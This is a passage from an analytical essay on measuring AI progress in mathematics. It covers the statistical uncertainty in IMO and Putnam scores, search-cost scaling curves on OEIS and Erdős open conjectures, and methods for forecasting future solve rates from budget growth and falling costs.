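|---|---|
| 4 of 6 | 22% to 96% |
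| 5 of 6 | 36% to 99.6% |
| 6 of 6 | 54% to 100% |
| 11 of 12 | 62% to 99.8% |
| 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The lower end of the interval for six out of six is the solve rate p at which a perfect score would happen only 2.5% of the time. Solving p^6 = 0.025 gives p = 0.54. So a system that can solve little more than half of all IMO-style problems could, with luck, solve all six problems in one year.

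All three IMO intervals overlap between 54% and 96%. A system with a constant 80% chance of solving each problem could produce any of the three scores. It would solve exactly four problems in 25% of contests, five in 39% and six in 26%.

This unchanging system would be less likely to produce the scores in rising order. Over three contests, its score would rise each time in only about 5% of cases. The order of the scores is therefore some evidence that AI systems improved, as the benchmarks in earlier sections also show. It is much weaker evidence of how fast they improved. The true solve rate could have gone from 30% to 99% over the two years, or from 85% to 95%, and a forecaster would make very different predictions from those two histories.

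More perfect scores would narrow the range only slowly. A system would have to solve 72 problems in a row, equal to twelve perfect IMOs, to raise the lower end of the interval to 95%. Combining contests helps a little. h1 solved all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam and all six of the 2026 IMO, which together give a lower end of 81%. But this pools results from two models as well as two exams, since h1 used GPT-5.2 for the Putnam and GPT-5.6 Sol for the IMO.

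Pooling the results of systems that took the same exam does not add independent data. In 2025, Deep Think, OpenAI's model and Seed-Prover 1.5 each solved Problems 1 to 5 and failed Problem 6, for a total of 15 out of 18. Treating these as 18 independent results would give an interval of 59% to 96%, much narrower than the one for a single system, but they all come from the same six problems. The three scores mostly show that one of those problems was much harder for AI than the rest.

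### Why the problems are not a random sample

The intervals above assume that each problem is drawn independently from the same pool, but the IMO's organizers choose the problems to make a balanced exam. Each day usually has an easy, a medium and a hard problem, as Epoch AI explained in an essay shortly before the 2025 contest.

This makes a score more repeatable on one exam and less informative about the next. Imagine a system that always solves four of the six problems and has a 10% chance on each of the other two. Its average chance is 70%, but it solves exactly four 81% of the time. With a 70% chance on every problem, it would do so only 32% of the time. Repeated runs would suggest that its ability is well measured. But if the two hard problems in the next contest happened to suit it, and it had a 90% chance on each, it would probably solve all six without having improved.

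The choice of subjects can affect a system's score. AlphaProof's two failures in 2024 were both combinatorics problems. By Epoch AI's count, eight of the ten most recent IMOs had at least one hard combinatorics problem, but only three had two at least as hard as Problem 5 of 2024, so the 2024 contest was a little unfavorable to AlphaProof. On past IMO problems, with its largest compute budget, AlphaProof solved about 73% of algebra and 20% of combinatorics, so replacing one typical combinatorics problem with a typical algebra problem would add about half a problem to its expected score. Geometry also matters, because a separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, handled it. AlphaGeometry 2 could solve 83% of the IMO geometry problems from the previous 25 years, and it solved the 2024 one within 19 seconds of receiving the formal statement.

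Human scores are an unreliable guide to which problems are hard for AI. In 2024, AlphaProof proved Problem 6, which only five contestants solved, but failed Problem 5, on which about a third of contestants got full marks. Epoch AI's essay attributes part of the difference to AlphaProof's argument for Problem 6, a long case-by-case analysis unlike any of the seven solutions in the official guide. The proof is correct and deserves full marks, but the approach would not have worked on a problem that needs a new idea.

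The times for *Seed-Prover 1.5* on the 2025 IMO also did not match the problems' nominal difficulty. It took 16.5 hours on Problem 1, nominally one of the two easiest, but five hours on Problem 3, nominally one of the two hardest.

For the same reason, we can't be sure that the 2026 contest was as hard as the 2025 one. Five students had perfect scores in 2025 and seven out of 666 did in 2026, so the exam was probably not far easier for the best students, but it could still have been easier for AI. Later contests could also become harder for AI, since Epoch AI points out that the organizers might start choosing problems that publicly available models can't solve.

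Medals are also hard to compare across years because the cutoffs depend on how the students do. The 2024 systems scored 28 points, equivalent to four complete solutions, and missed gold by one point. The same score was enough for gold in three of the ten years that Epoch AI looked at. In 2025 the threshold was 35 points, exactly what Google and OpenAI scored, so the improvement from silver to gold amounted to one more problem. The share of contestants who win gold also varies. It was 58 of 609 in 2024 and, according to The Express Tribune, 67 of 630 in 2025.

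### What else changed from year to year

Changing the time limit alone can change a score by more than the whole rise from 2024 to 2026. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved two of the six 2025 IMO problems within 4.5 hours (the students' time limit), three within five hours, four within eight and five within 16.5. AlphaProof needed two to three days for each of its three problems in 2024, so with a 4.5-hour limit its team would have had only the geometry proof.

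These comparisons are a little unfair to the provers, because their developers could have used more chips to finish sooner. For the same reason, we can't infer from a time limit how much search a system did. The companies behind the officially graded scores didn't announce their compute budgets, so we can't place those scores on a curve of performance against search compute.

The kind of proof changed too. In 2024, people translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean. In 2025, Google's and OpenAI's models read the original problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. This made the task easier in that the problems needed no translation and the proofs didn't have to satisfy Lean in every detail, but harder in that the models had no Lean checker to help them discard failed attempts. Nobody has measured the net effect on IMO scores.

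Separating Lean proofs from ordinary-language proofs leaves two very short series. In Lean, AI systems solved three non-geometry problems in 2024, four in 2025, with a different developer and method, and all six problems in 2026. Ordinary-language proofs have no comparable 2024 score. Google DeepMind tried such a system on the 2024 problems but reported only that the results "showed great promise".

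Companies can also stay silent when their models do badly, a possibility Epoch AI raised for AlphaProof before the 2025 contest. Suppose ten companies each have a system that solves 60% of IMO problems, and their successes are independent. Each has less than a 5% chance of a perfect score, but there is a 38% chance that at least one gets it. If only that company makes an announcement, the public will think the technology is much better than it is.

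A line through each year's best score reflects better models, but also different amounts of search, different proof formats, different problems and a growing number of entrants. The trend also can't continue for long, because the contest has only six problems. If the best score rose by one problem a year, it would exceed that maximum in 2027.

### Better evidence from the same contests

Contests are worth taking seriously even without that line, because new problems are still the best protection against leaked solutions. A model may still recognize a related result, however.

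Knowing related results can help, since an author may take the idea for a problem from research that students are unlikely to know. Epoch AI gives the example of Problem 3 from the 2025 USAMO, the US national olympiad. Language models recognized its connection to a topic called Gabriel graphs, but that was not enough for them to solve it.

Luck in individual runs is also a poor explanation for so many systems succeeding at the same time. If six independent systems each had an 80% chance on every problem, all six would get perfect scores only about once in 3,000 contests. Selective reporting, too, can explain one perfect score more easily than six. The actual systems are not fully independent, since h1 and Humanfia both used GPT-5.6 Sol, and nobody knows how many other companies tried and failed. But h1 also solved all six problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $54.37 per problem, and the two officially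 graded systems came from companies with their own models.

The success of many systems on the 2026 exam is strong evidence that its problems were within reach of several leading systems, but it doesn't rule out luck in the choice of problems. Even a hundred more perfect scores on that exam would hardly help to predict whether the 2027 problems will also be within reach.

For measuring progress, it is more useful to give one contest to several models than to compare the best scores from different contests. Moalla and colleagues did this with h1 on the 2025 Putnam:

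| Model in h1 | Solved in a single run | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 of 12 | $119 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12 of 12 | $47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 of 12 | $25.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12 of 12 | $7.87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 of 12 | $7.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 12 of 12 | $6.84 |

All the models attempted the same problems, so an easier exam can't explain the differences. Across the three versions of Claude Opus, the number of solved problems rose from seven to twelve while the cost fell by a factor of about fifteen, so more spending can't explain the improvement. Cost also distinguishes models with equal scores. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 both solved every problem, but GPT-5.5 did it for about a seventh of the price.

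The comparison in the table is not perfectly controlled. The first two models used Numina's Lean versions of the problems, while the others used PutnamBench's. The newer models may also have seen published solutions, which would make them look more capable and more efficient than they are. Running old and new models on a contest as soon as it takes place would ensure that none of them had seen its solutions.

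## Do the curves hold on open problems?

Every contest problem has a known solution that is short enough for a student to write out in an afternoon. An open conjecture may be false, or its shortest proof may run to hundreds of pages. We therefore can't infer from a scaling curve for contest problems how many open problems a tenfold larger budget would settle.

In 2026 researchers began to measure directly whether the curves hold on open problems, and the answer depends heavily on which problems they choose. Claude Fable 5 settled 44% of one sample of open conjectures with a budget of $200 each, but none of the 68 in another set with $300 each.

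### A search curve for integer sequences

The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) records conjectures alongside its sequences. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus team collected 2,649 that were still open. They had Gemini choose 500 that seemed interesting, not famous and suited to automated proof, and a Gemini-based agent wrote these in Lean. Eight were dropped for technical reasons, leaving 492. *OEIS OPEN* (Adamczewski, 2026) used them to test general-purpose language models.

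One of the conjectures states that the remainders of 1², 2², …, n² on division by n never add up to more than (n² − 1)/2, rounded down. The models worked in a simple loop with Lean, a text editor and software for calculation, but no internet access. They could try to prove either the conjecture or its negation.

With a budget of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of the 492 conjectures (30%), GPT-5.5 settled 26%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash settled 22%. With $200 per conjecture, GPT-5.6 Sol settled 43% of a random subset of 100, and Claude Fable 5 settled 44%.

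Adamczewski also recorded how much each model had spent when it succeeded, so a single run gives an estimate of the solve rate at every smaller budget. The solve rate rose by about ten percentage points with each tenfold increase in spending, with no clear plateau. These estimates are imperfect because the models could see their budgets, and a model with only $5 might work differently from one spending the first $5 of $50.

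A gain of ten points is larger than the average gain in any sweep that varied the budget per problem on past contest problems. Those averages ranged from under one point to about seven. The slope depends on how difficulty is spread within each set, so this doesn't mean that search helps more on open problems than on contest problems.

The slope also doesn't explain the whole difference between 30% at $50 and 44% at $200. On a log scale, a fourfold increase in spending is 0.6 of a tenfold one, so it should add about six points. The other eight come from a newer model and from luck in the choice of subset. In its $50 run, Opus had settled at least 35 of the 100 conjectures in the subset, compared with 30% of the full set. Adamczewski estimates that the best models would settle about 216 of the 492 conjectures at $200 each, which may be a little high because the subset seems easier than the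 full set.

The successful Opus runs cost $10 on average. If all the failed runs used their full $50, the cost including failures was about $127 per settled conjecture.

### AlphaProof Nexus on the same conjectures

AlphaProof Nexus had already attempted all 492 problems and settled 44, or 9%. Its full version works on proof sketches, which are Lean files that compile but still have gaps. Copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro revise the sketches and can pass individual gaps to AlphaProof. A smaller Gemini model ranks the sketches by plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the system develops the highest-ranked ones more often. It stops when a sketch has no gaps left.

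Adamczewski's simple loop settled more than three times as many conjectures at what he calls a similar cost. He takes this as support for giving models simple tools rather than elaborate procedures, but the comparison is too loose to establish that. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro two months before GPT-5.5 and three months before Opus 4.8, so the newer models may account for much of the difference.

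The costs are also hard to compare. The Nexus figure of about $10 per settled conjecture, and up to $50 for the hardest few, is an estimate its developers gave Adamczewski in correspondence. It covers only the successes, and the 448 failures could have cost far more in one system than in the other.

Even the counts are not quite equivalent. People reviewed all 44 conjectures that Nexus settled and found no misformalizations, whereas Adamczewski used the Lean statements without further review. He also notes that the public repository contains only 38 of the 44 proofs.

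### Sixty-eight problems chosen for their difficulty

Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, mostly in number theory and combinatorics, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. Bloom has criticized using the whole catalogue as a benchmark because the problems vary widely in difficulty and in how much people have worked on them. Many of the problems AI systems have solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques.

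*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) instead uses difficult and interesting problems that Bloom selected from the 652 that were still open. A solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. The resulting benchmark has 68 conjectures. Five models made one attempt at each, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two problems, disproving Problem 74 for $218 and proving Problem 126 for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none, although Sol and Fable 5 had settled over 40% of the OEIS subset with a smaller budget. The software around the models here added helper agents and a collection of mathematics papers, but neither addition had changed the results on the OEIS subset. Almost all of the difference in results must therefore come from the problems.

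A pricing mistake gave Astra more search than the researchers intended. Their software calculated costs using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which were about half of Astra's, so attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had spent $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and excluded a third success, a disproof of Problem 1, because it had cost $405. The run gives two points on a search curve, with two conjectures settled at $300 and three at around $550, but one extra success is too little to estimate a slope.

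Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of two from 1 to 2^(n−1) form such a set. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set is at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, some such set has a largest number below that fraction of 2^n.

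### What $10,000 per solution means

Attempting all 68 conjectures at $300 each costs at most $20,400. With two successes, that is $10,200 per settled conjecture, which Adamczewski and Bloom round to $10,000.

This figure is very uncertain. If the 68 problems are a random sample of similar ones, two successes give a 95% interval of 0.4% to 10% for the success rate, calculated the same way as for the contests. The cost per solution could then be between $3,000 and $84,000.

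It is also an average over very different problems, as further attempts with Astra showed. These attempts were less systematic, with different budgets and settings. Including the benchmark run, Astra settled five of the 68 conjectures at least once:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
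| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra made another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures, between two and five at each, and every attempt failed. So one can't pick an open problem and expect to solve it for $10,000. Problem 74 cost about $160 per solution, but for most of the others nobody knows whether any affordable amount of search would be enough. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or $44,000 for each of the five settled conjectures, though some of that money was spent solving the same problems again.

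The repeats also make it unlikely that Astra's lead over the other models was luck. Astra settled Problems 74 and 126 in all ten attempts, each time for less than $300, and the other four models failed at both. With only one attempt per problem, two successes against none could easily have happened by chance.

More attempts at $300 might not have settled the other three problems, because every successful attempt on them cost more than that. The larger budget per attempt seems to have mattered for these problems, as it did for h1 on a different group of Erdős problems. But a few failures don't show that a problem is out of reach, since only one of three attempts succeeded on each of Problems 548 and 571.

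After what they call a superficial examination, Adamczewski and Bloom count three distinct arguments among Astra's six disproofs of Problem 74 and three among its four proofs of Problem 126.

### Solved and open statements in one collection

*Formal Conjectures*, Google DeepMind's collection of Lean statements, contains open conjectures and results that people have already proved. Its developers drew a random sample of 100 open statements and another of 100 from the rest.

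On the sample without open problems, AlphaProof's solve rate rose from 43.1% with 1,000 simulations per problem to 48.7% with 16,000, averaged over ten runs. The method was the same at both budgets, unlike in the full sweep on past IMO and Putnam problems. The gain is about 4.7 percentage points per tenfold increase in simulations, well within the range for contest problems.

But only 50 of the 100 statements in the sample are research results. The rest are textbook theorems, basic facts about definitions, and statements that test whether a definition behaves as intended. Mathematicians already had an argument for each research result, though the prover had to find its own Lean proof.

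The first runs of AlphaProof, AlphaProof Nexus and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved none of the problems in the open sample, with budgets that the developers describe as modest. A development version of Nexus proved 66% of the other sample, so the failure was not due to a general inability to write Lean proofs of this kind.

The maintainers have since reclassified 17 of the 100 open statements as solved. Thirteen now have formal proofs, and one follows from a newly settled conjecture. Mathematicians had already settled the other three, which the database still listed as open. These 17 results didn't come from a single system or a fixed amount of compute, so they don't form a search curve.

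The results for h1 show a similar gap. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Moalla and colleagues solved 78 of the 100 statements in the sample without open problems. h1 settled eight (3.4%) of 236 open targets selected from the same collection. Three of the eight are OEIS conjectures, two are variants of Erdős problems, two are from a list of graph theory conjectures, and one concerns the existence of a certain entangled quantum state.

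AlphaProof Nexus had a similar success rate. It attempted all 353 Erdős statements then in the collection and settled nine, or 2.5%. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that these nine belong to only seven problems, because the collection lists parts and variants of a problem as separate statements. They consider four of the seven unambiguously resolved.

### False conjectures and faulty statements

Whoever sets a contest problem knows that its claim is true. An open conjecture may be false, so a prover has to look for both a proof and a disproof, and some of the search goes into trying to prove false statements.

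False conjectures are not always harder, however, because one counterexample can be enough to disprove them. Zhi-Wei Sun conjectured in 2013 that a certain sequence always stays below twice the nth prime minus two. A model in Adamczewski's test found that this fails at n = 550,172. The disproof cost $56 and required a program for the calculation and a Lean proof that the program was correct. More search can help a great deal with such a problem if the first counterexample is just beyond the cases already checked, but checking more cases will never settle the problem if there is no counterexample.

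Faulty Lean statements can raise the low-compute end of a search curve, because they are often easier to settle than the intended conjectures. For example, h1 produced a short disproof of the Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture, which mathematicians had already proved, because the Lean statement lacked a hypothesis. Moalla and colleagues reported this as a misformalization and did not count it among the eight successes.

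Such errors are common even in a collection that experts review. *Formal Conjectures* reports an audit of 100 statements, a sample that excluded open problems, in which at least 14 did not match the intended meaning. Four of these were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. Conjectures about integers carry less risk because they need fewer specialized definitions. Still, a second proof checker reduced Opus's count on the OEIS conjectures from 147 to 144. It rejected proofs of five statements with an unusual defect and accepted two proofs that the first checker had run out of resources to verify.

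### Theory missing from the library

Mathlib contains nearly all the mathematics that contest problems need, apart from some geometry. A proof of an open conjecture, however, may depend on theorems that specialists consider standard but that nobody has yet written in Lean. The prover then has to write them itself, and if it fails, it could score zero even with the right idea for the conjecture. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that writing these theorems can take more work than the new argument.

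Missing theory can change the shape of the curve. Suppose a proof needs theory that takes $1,000 of compute to develop, plus a new argument that takes another $100. Raising the budget from $10 to $1,000 will produce no proof, but a few hundred dollars more may be enough. If someone adds the missing theory to Mathlib, the same model could solve the problem cheaply.

Missing definitions also limit which conjectures can enter a benchmark. More than half of the statements in *Formal Conjectures* belong to number theory and combinatorics, where many problems have short statements. A search curve for these fields may not apply to fields where stating a problem takes a lot of new Lean code.

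### Successes among the easier conjectures

The selection of the OEIS conjectures favoured ones that automated provers might settle. Adamczewski thinks most had received little attention, and 47% of the conjectures concern sequences whose OEIS entries list no links or references. A long-standing conjecture that many specialists have failed to settle is more likely to be hard than one that nobody has tried, so the same curve shouldn't be used for both groups.

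The OEIS conjectures are also less varied than their number suggests. Sun proposed 37% of them. The four most expensive resolutions in Adamczewski's list were all congruences proposed by Peter Bala, and three of them have the same form:

a(np^r) ≡ a(np^(r−1)) (mod p^(3r))

Here p is a prime of at least 5, and the sequence a differs between conjectures. One of the eight targets that h1 settled is a special case of this pattern for another sequence. A model that learns to handle such congruences may settle many conjectures at once, which would raise its solve rate without a comparable improvement on other problems.

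AI systems have also solved three well-known Erdős problems, including the unit distance conjecture, and Bloom calls these solutions a watershed for AI in mathematics. But announced solutions have the same reporting bias as contest scores. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "Successes are announced and failures are not."

The search behind such a result can also be much larger than in the benchmarks. Moalla and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of its work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in which about 10,000 agents exchanged millions of messages over 88 hours. The controlled tests, with budgets of $50 to $300, are therefore weak evidence of what a laboratory could achieve by concentrating its resources on one problem.

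### Do research problems need the research literature?

Seed-Prover 1.5 gives another reason to expect weaker results outside contests. Contest authors design problems that people can solve without the research literature, whereas new research usually builds on earlier papers. A prover that can solve every Putnam problem may therefore still be unable to build on those papers.

The 2026 results support part of this argument. The best models solve nearly every contest problem, but most of them settled none of Bloom's 68. Lack of access to papers cannot fully explain the difference, because all five models had an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. Adamczewski compared runs with and without the same collection on the OEIS subset and found that it brought no improvement.

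That comparison doesn't show that the literature is unnecessary. The models had presumably learned many standard results in training, and the collection contained nothing later than 2022. The OEIS conjectures may also need fewer specialized papers than Bloom's problems do. Nobody has published a comparison for Bloom's problems that leaves out the collection.

An elementary statement can still require advanced mathematics. Claude Fable 5 proved the conjecture about the remainders of square numbers at a cost of $86. According to a summary by another language model, the proof used Gauss sums and Dirichlet L-series, which are tools from university-level number theory that a contest author would normally avoid. The model could evidently apply enough theory in Lean to solve that problem. Its failure on all 68 of Bloom's problems is harder to diagnose, because it could have lacked a published result,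 a new idea or enough budget to finish the Lean proof, and each would produce the same score of zero.

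## How can a search curve be turned into a forecast?

A search curve shows what one system solves at various budgets on the day of the test. To forecast a later solve rate, one also needs to know how much people will spend per problem by then, how much better the models will be, and how many of the problems can be solved at all. If the curve is log-linear, all of this fits into one formula:

solve rate = s + m · (log₁₀(B/B₀) + g · t), up to a maximum of c

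Here s is the solve rate at the tested budget B₀, m is the slope in percentage points per tenfold increase in budget, and B is the budget per problem t years later. Better models reach the same result with a smaller budget, and g measures this in tenfold reductions per year. The cap c is the share of statements that have a proof or, where the test accepts one, a disproof.

### Fix the problems and the system

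The slope m applies only to one prover on one set of problems, so a forecaster should first specify both. It would be convenient to measure the curve on easy problems and use it to predict results on hard ones. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, did this for Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 with AlphaZero, a program that learns games by playing against itself. The training compute needed for perfect play rose sevenfold with each step in board size, and curves fitted to small boards predicted the results on larger ones.

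Theorem proving has no equivalent of board size, so we can't measure how much larger an open conjecture is than a Putnam problem.

The problem set must also contain enough solved problems to show a trend. Most models settled none of Bloom's 68 Erdős problems, so their results give no slope to extrapolate. The OEIS conjectures are more useful for forecasting. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 30% of them at $50 each, and solve rates rose by roughly ten percentage points per tenfold increase in spending.

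### Fit the curve and its uncertainty

Extending that line by two tenfold increases gives 50% at $5,000 per conjecture. Five more give 100% at $500 million. The second figure is much less reliable, because a small error in the slope grows with distance:

| Points per tenfold | Budget for 50% | Budget for 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | $16,000 | $28 billion |
| 10 | $5,000 | $500 million |
| 12 | $2,300 | $34 million |

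The forecast also depends on the choice of curve. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) relates the log-odds of a benchmark score to the logarithm of its cost. If the OEIS solve rate was 20% at $5 and 30% at $50, a straight line in log-odds gives 56% at $5,000 and 95% at $500 million, and never reaches 100%. A straight line in the solve rate itself, also plotted against the logarithm of cost, gives a similar 50% at $5,000 but reaches 100% at $500 million.

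Dividing the sampling error by the curve's slope gives the equivalent change in search budget. With 492 conjectures, the 95% margin around 30% is about four points. At a slope of ten points per tenfold increase in budget, that is equivalent to changing the budget by a factor of 2.5. With only 100 conjectures, the margin is about ten points, equivalent to a factor of ten.

AlphaProof's results on IMO combinatorics are a much worse basis for a forecast. If each further tenfold increase in compute helped as much as the last one, AlphaProof would need eleven more to solve half the problems, but the last increase probably added only two proofs. The estimate would be 22 if it had added one proof and about seven if it had added three. Fitting a straight line in log-odds instead gives eight. The forecast is very imprecise, but even seven tenfold increases would mean five billion TPU-days per problem,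 which nobody could afford.

A good check is to fit the curve without the results from the largest budgets and see whether it predicts them. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which proposes curves whose slope can change smoothly, did this with data from one of Jones's Hex networks and reports an accurate extrapolation of playing strength to larger search trees. The network had always trained with 64-node trees, so only the search at test time varied. The result is encouraging for a fixed system, but Jones's trees ranged only from 1 to 512 nodes, less than three tenfold increases. The $500 million forecast extends seven tenfold increases beyond its data.

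### Project what people will pay

If the line holds, a cap of $5,000 per conjecture would mean spending about $2,700 on average, because successful attempts stop early. The total for all 492 conjectures would be about $1.3 million. This would settle about 98 more conjectures than a $50 cap, at around $13,000 for each additional one. With a cap of $500 million per conjecture, the whole set would cost about $11 billion. By comparison, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

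Epoch AI also estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If budgets per conjecture grew fourfold a year, search alone would add about six points each year on the OEIS set. But companies need that compute for training and for paying customers too, so total spending is only a rough guide to search budgets.

A company can increase its budget per problem faster than its total spending by working on fewer problems. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. They cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. A company that wants a particular result may therefore pay $5,000 for an attempt, but it is unlikely to pay that much for every conjecture in an encyclopedia.

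### Add the shift from better models

If the cost of a given result falls tenfold in a year, the same budget buys what would have taken ten times as much money a year earlier. Published estimates of the annual fall differ widely.

In *The plunging price of thought*, an Epoch AI report, Roodman (2026) finds that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this cost fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025 on benchmarks of science questions, competition mathematics and software engineering. They attribute about a threefold fall to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition.

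Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, gets a much lower figure. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year (95% interval: about 10% to 59%), or a factor of 1.7.

The next table applies these rates to the OEIS conjectures, with the budget held at $50 and a slope of ten points per tenfold.

| Estimate | What becomes cheaper | Annual fall | Points per year | Years from 30% to 50% |
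|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | reaching a benchmark score | 13× | 11 | 1.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, high | reaching a benchmark score | 10× | 10 | 2.0 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, low | reaching a benchmark score | 5× | 7 | 2.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms only | reaching a benchmark score | 3× | 5 | 4.2 |
| Zhu | a token at constant capability | 1.7× | 2 | 9.0 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between the price of a token and the cost of a finished task. In Epoch AI's example, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, but the total cost still fell about threefold, a saving that the price per token doesn't show.

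Zhu also calculated prices per completed task and could not establish a decline. But the token counts come from a single measurement in mid-2026, which Zhu also applied to earlier months. They cover only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in Epoch AI's data, so Zhu does not consider the calculation a test of Epoch AI's result.

The estimates are also based on different sets of models. Roodman looks for the cheapest way to reach a score, while Zhu's index covers models across the market. When Gundlach and colleagues included models off the price-performance frontier, their estimate fell by almost half.

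How fast costs fall also depends on the level of performance. In the same study, the cost of achieving scores in the highest range on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest range. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the price per token fell between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the performance milestone.

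The rate of decline also varies over time. Half of the total fall in Zhu's index happened in February and September 2025, when new models arrived, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor*, a Turkish article on Epoch AI's study, reports that prices fell by 66% per quarter at first and 32% per quarter two years later. The annual rate of decline therefore slowed from about 75-fold to less than fivefold.

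The cost of the whole task matters more for a prover than the price of a token, so I would start from the five- to 13-fold estimates. However, none of them measures Lean proofs, and the few direct comparisons are hard to turn into a rate. On the *Formal Conjectures* sample without open problems, h1 needed a cap of $25 per problem to solve 66 of 100 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Moalla and colleagues needed less than $9 with GPT-5.6 Sol and the same harness, a nearly threefold saving between two models from 2026.

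From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, h1's cost for the 2025 Putnam fell sevenfold in less than five months. That would be more than a hundredfold per year, but a rate based on two models is unreliable.

Because of these shifts, a forecast based only on AlphaProof's slope would have predicted far too little progress. On the same *Formal Conjectures* sample, AlphaProof solved 48.7% and gained 4.7 points per tenfold increase in simulations. At that rate, it would need more than a million times as many simulations to reach the 78% that h1 achieved with GPT-5.6 Sol. Even DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive open model, matched AlphaProof's best published count of 50 with an estimated cap below $0.30 per problem. h1 is a different kind of prover with its own search curve, so extrapolating AlphaProof's curve could not have predicted h1's results.

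The same happened in contests. AlphaProof failed both combinatorics problems at the 2024 IMO, and the perfect IMO scores of 2026 clearly did not come from giving AlphaProof more search compute.

### Avoid counting an improvement twice

If a forecaster expects the cost of a fixed result to fall tenfold next year, that adds ten points at a $50 budget on the OEIS line. Adding another ten points for better models would count the same improvement twice, because better models are the main reason the cost falls.

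When Zhu followed the same models from month to month, their prices fell by only about 7% a year. The rest of the 40% came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices. If a forecast already includes a separate estimate of model improvement, adding more than the 7% would count some of that improvement twice. The 7% is worth about 0.3 points a year on the OEIS line.

The budget's unit matters for the same reason. Cheaper chips increase the compute that a dollar budget buys, but they don't change a budget in TPU-days, so a forecast based on TPU-days should use only the algorithmic part of the fall. At the threefold annual rate from Gundlach and colleagues, algorithmic progress would take 23 years to match AlphaProof's eleven tenfold increases in compute.

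Forecasters can also count spending twice if they extend a trend in the best published scores and then add the effect of expected budget growth. The trend already includes the effect of larger budgets, because developers have been spending more to get those scores. Gundlach and colleagues measured this by fitting the trend in scores over time with and without a control for cost. Holding cost constant roughly halved the rate of improvement on GPQA Diamond, but had a much smaller effect on the rates for competition mathematics and software engineering.

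Keeping the budget separate, as in the formula above, avoids both errors. B then covers higher spending, and g covers everything that makes a given result cheaper.

### Cap the result

A forecast solve rate also cannexceed the share of problems that can be settled. On PutnamBench, h1 stayed at 670 of 672 problems solved until the maintainers corrected a statement. OEIS Open accepts disproofs, so false conjectures do not lower this limit. But Adamczewski notes that a conjecture could be independent of Lean's axioms, and it would then have neither a proof nor a disproof.

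The cap can be far below 100%. The problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems, another collection from Epoch AI, require constructing concrete objects such as graphs or algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of these problems have no solution of the required kind, which puts the cap between 60% and 90%. No such estimate exists for the OEIS conjectures. If 10% of them could not be settled, the line would end at $50 million per conjecture, and raising spending to $500 million would not settle any more.

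For a nearer date, the cap hardly matters and the other steps give a usable range. Suppose the budget grows fourfold a year, from $50 to $800 in two years, and the cost of a fixed result falls five- to tenfold a year. With a slope between 8 and 12 points, the formula gives a solve rate of 51% to 68%. If the budget stays at $50, the range is 41% to 54%. These ranges leave out sampling error and the possibility that the slope changes.

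They also assume that better models move the whole curve without changing its shape, and that they arrive at a steady rate. Adamczewski's results are too coarse to test this. At $200 per conjecture, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were only a few points ahead of the previous generation, well within the margin of error for 100 conjectures.

### Trading training for search

Developers can also get a better result by training a larger model and searching less. Jones measured this trade-off in the board game Hex by testing the same networks with search trees of different sizes. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the search compute needed for the same performance by a factor of about 15, down to the minimum of a single node.

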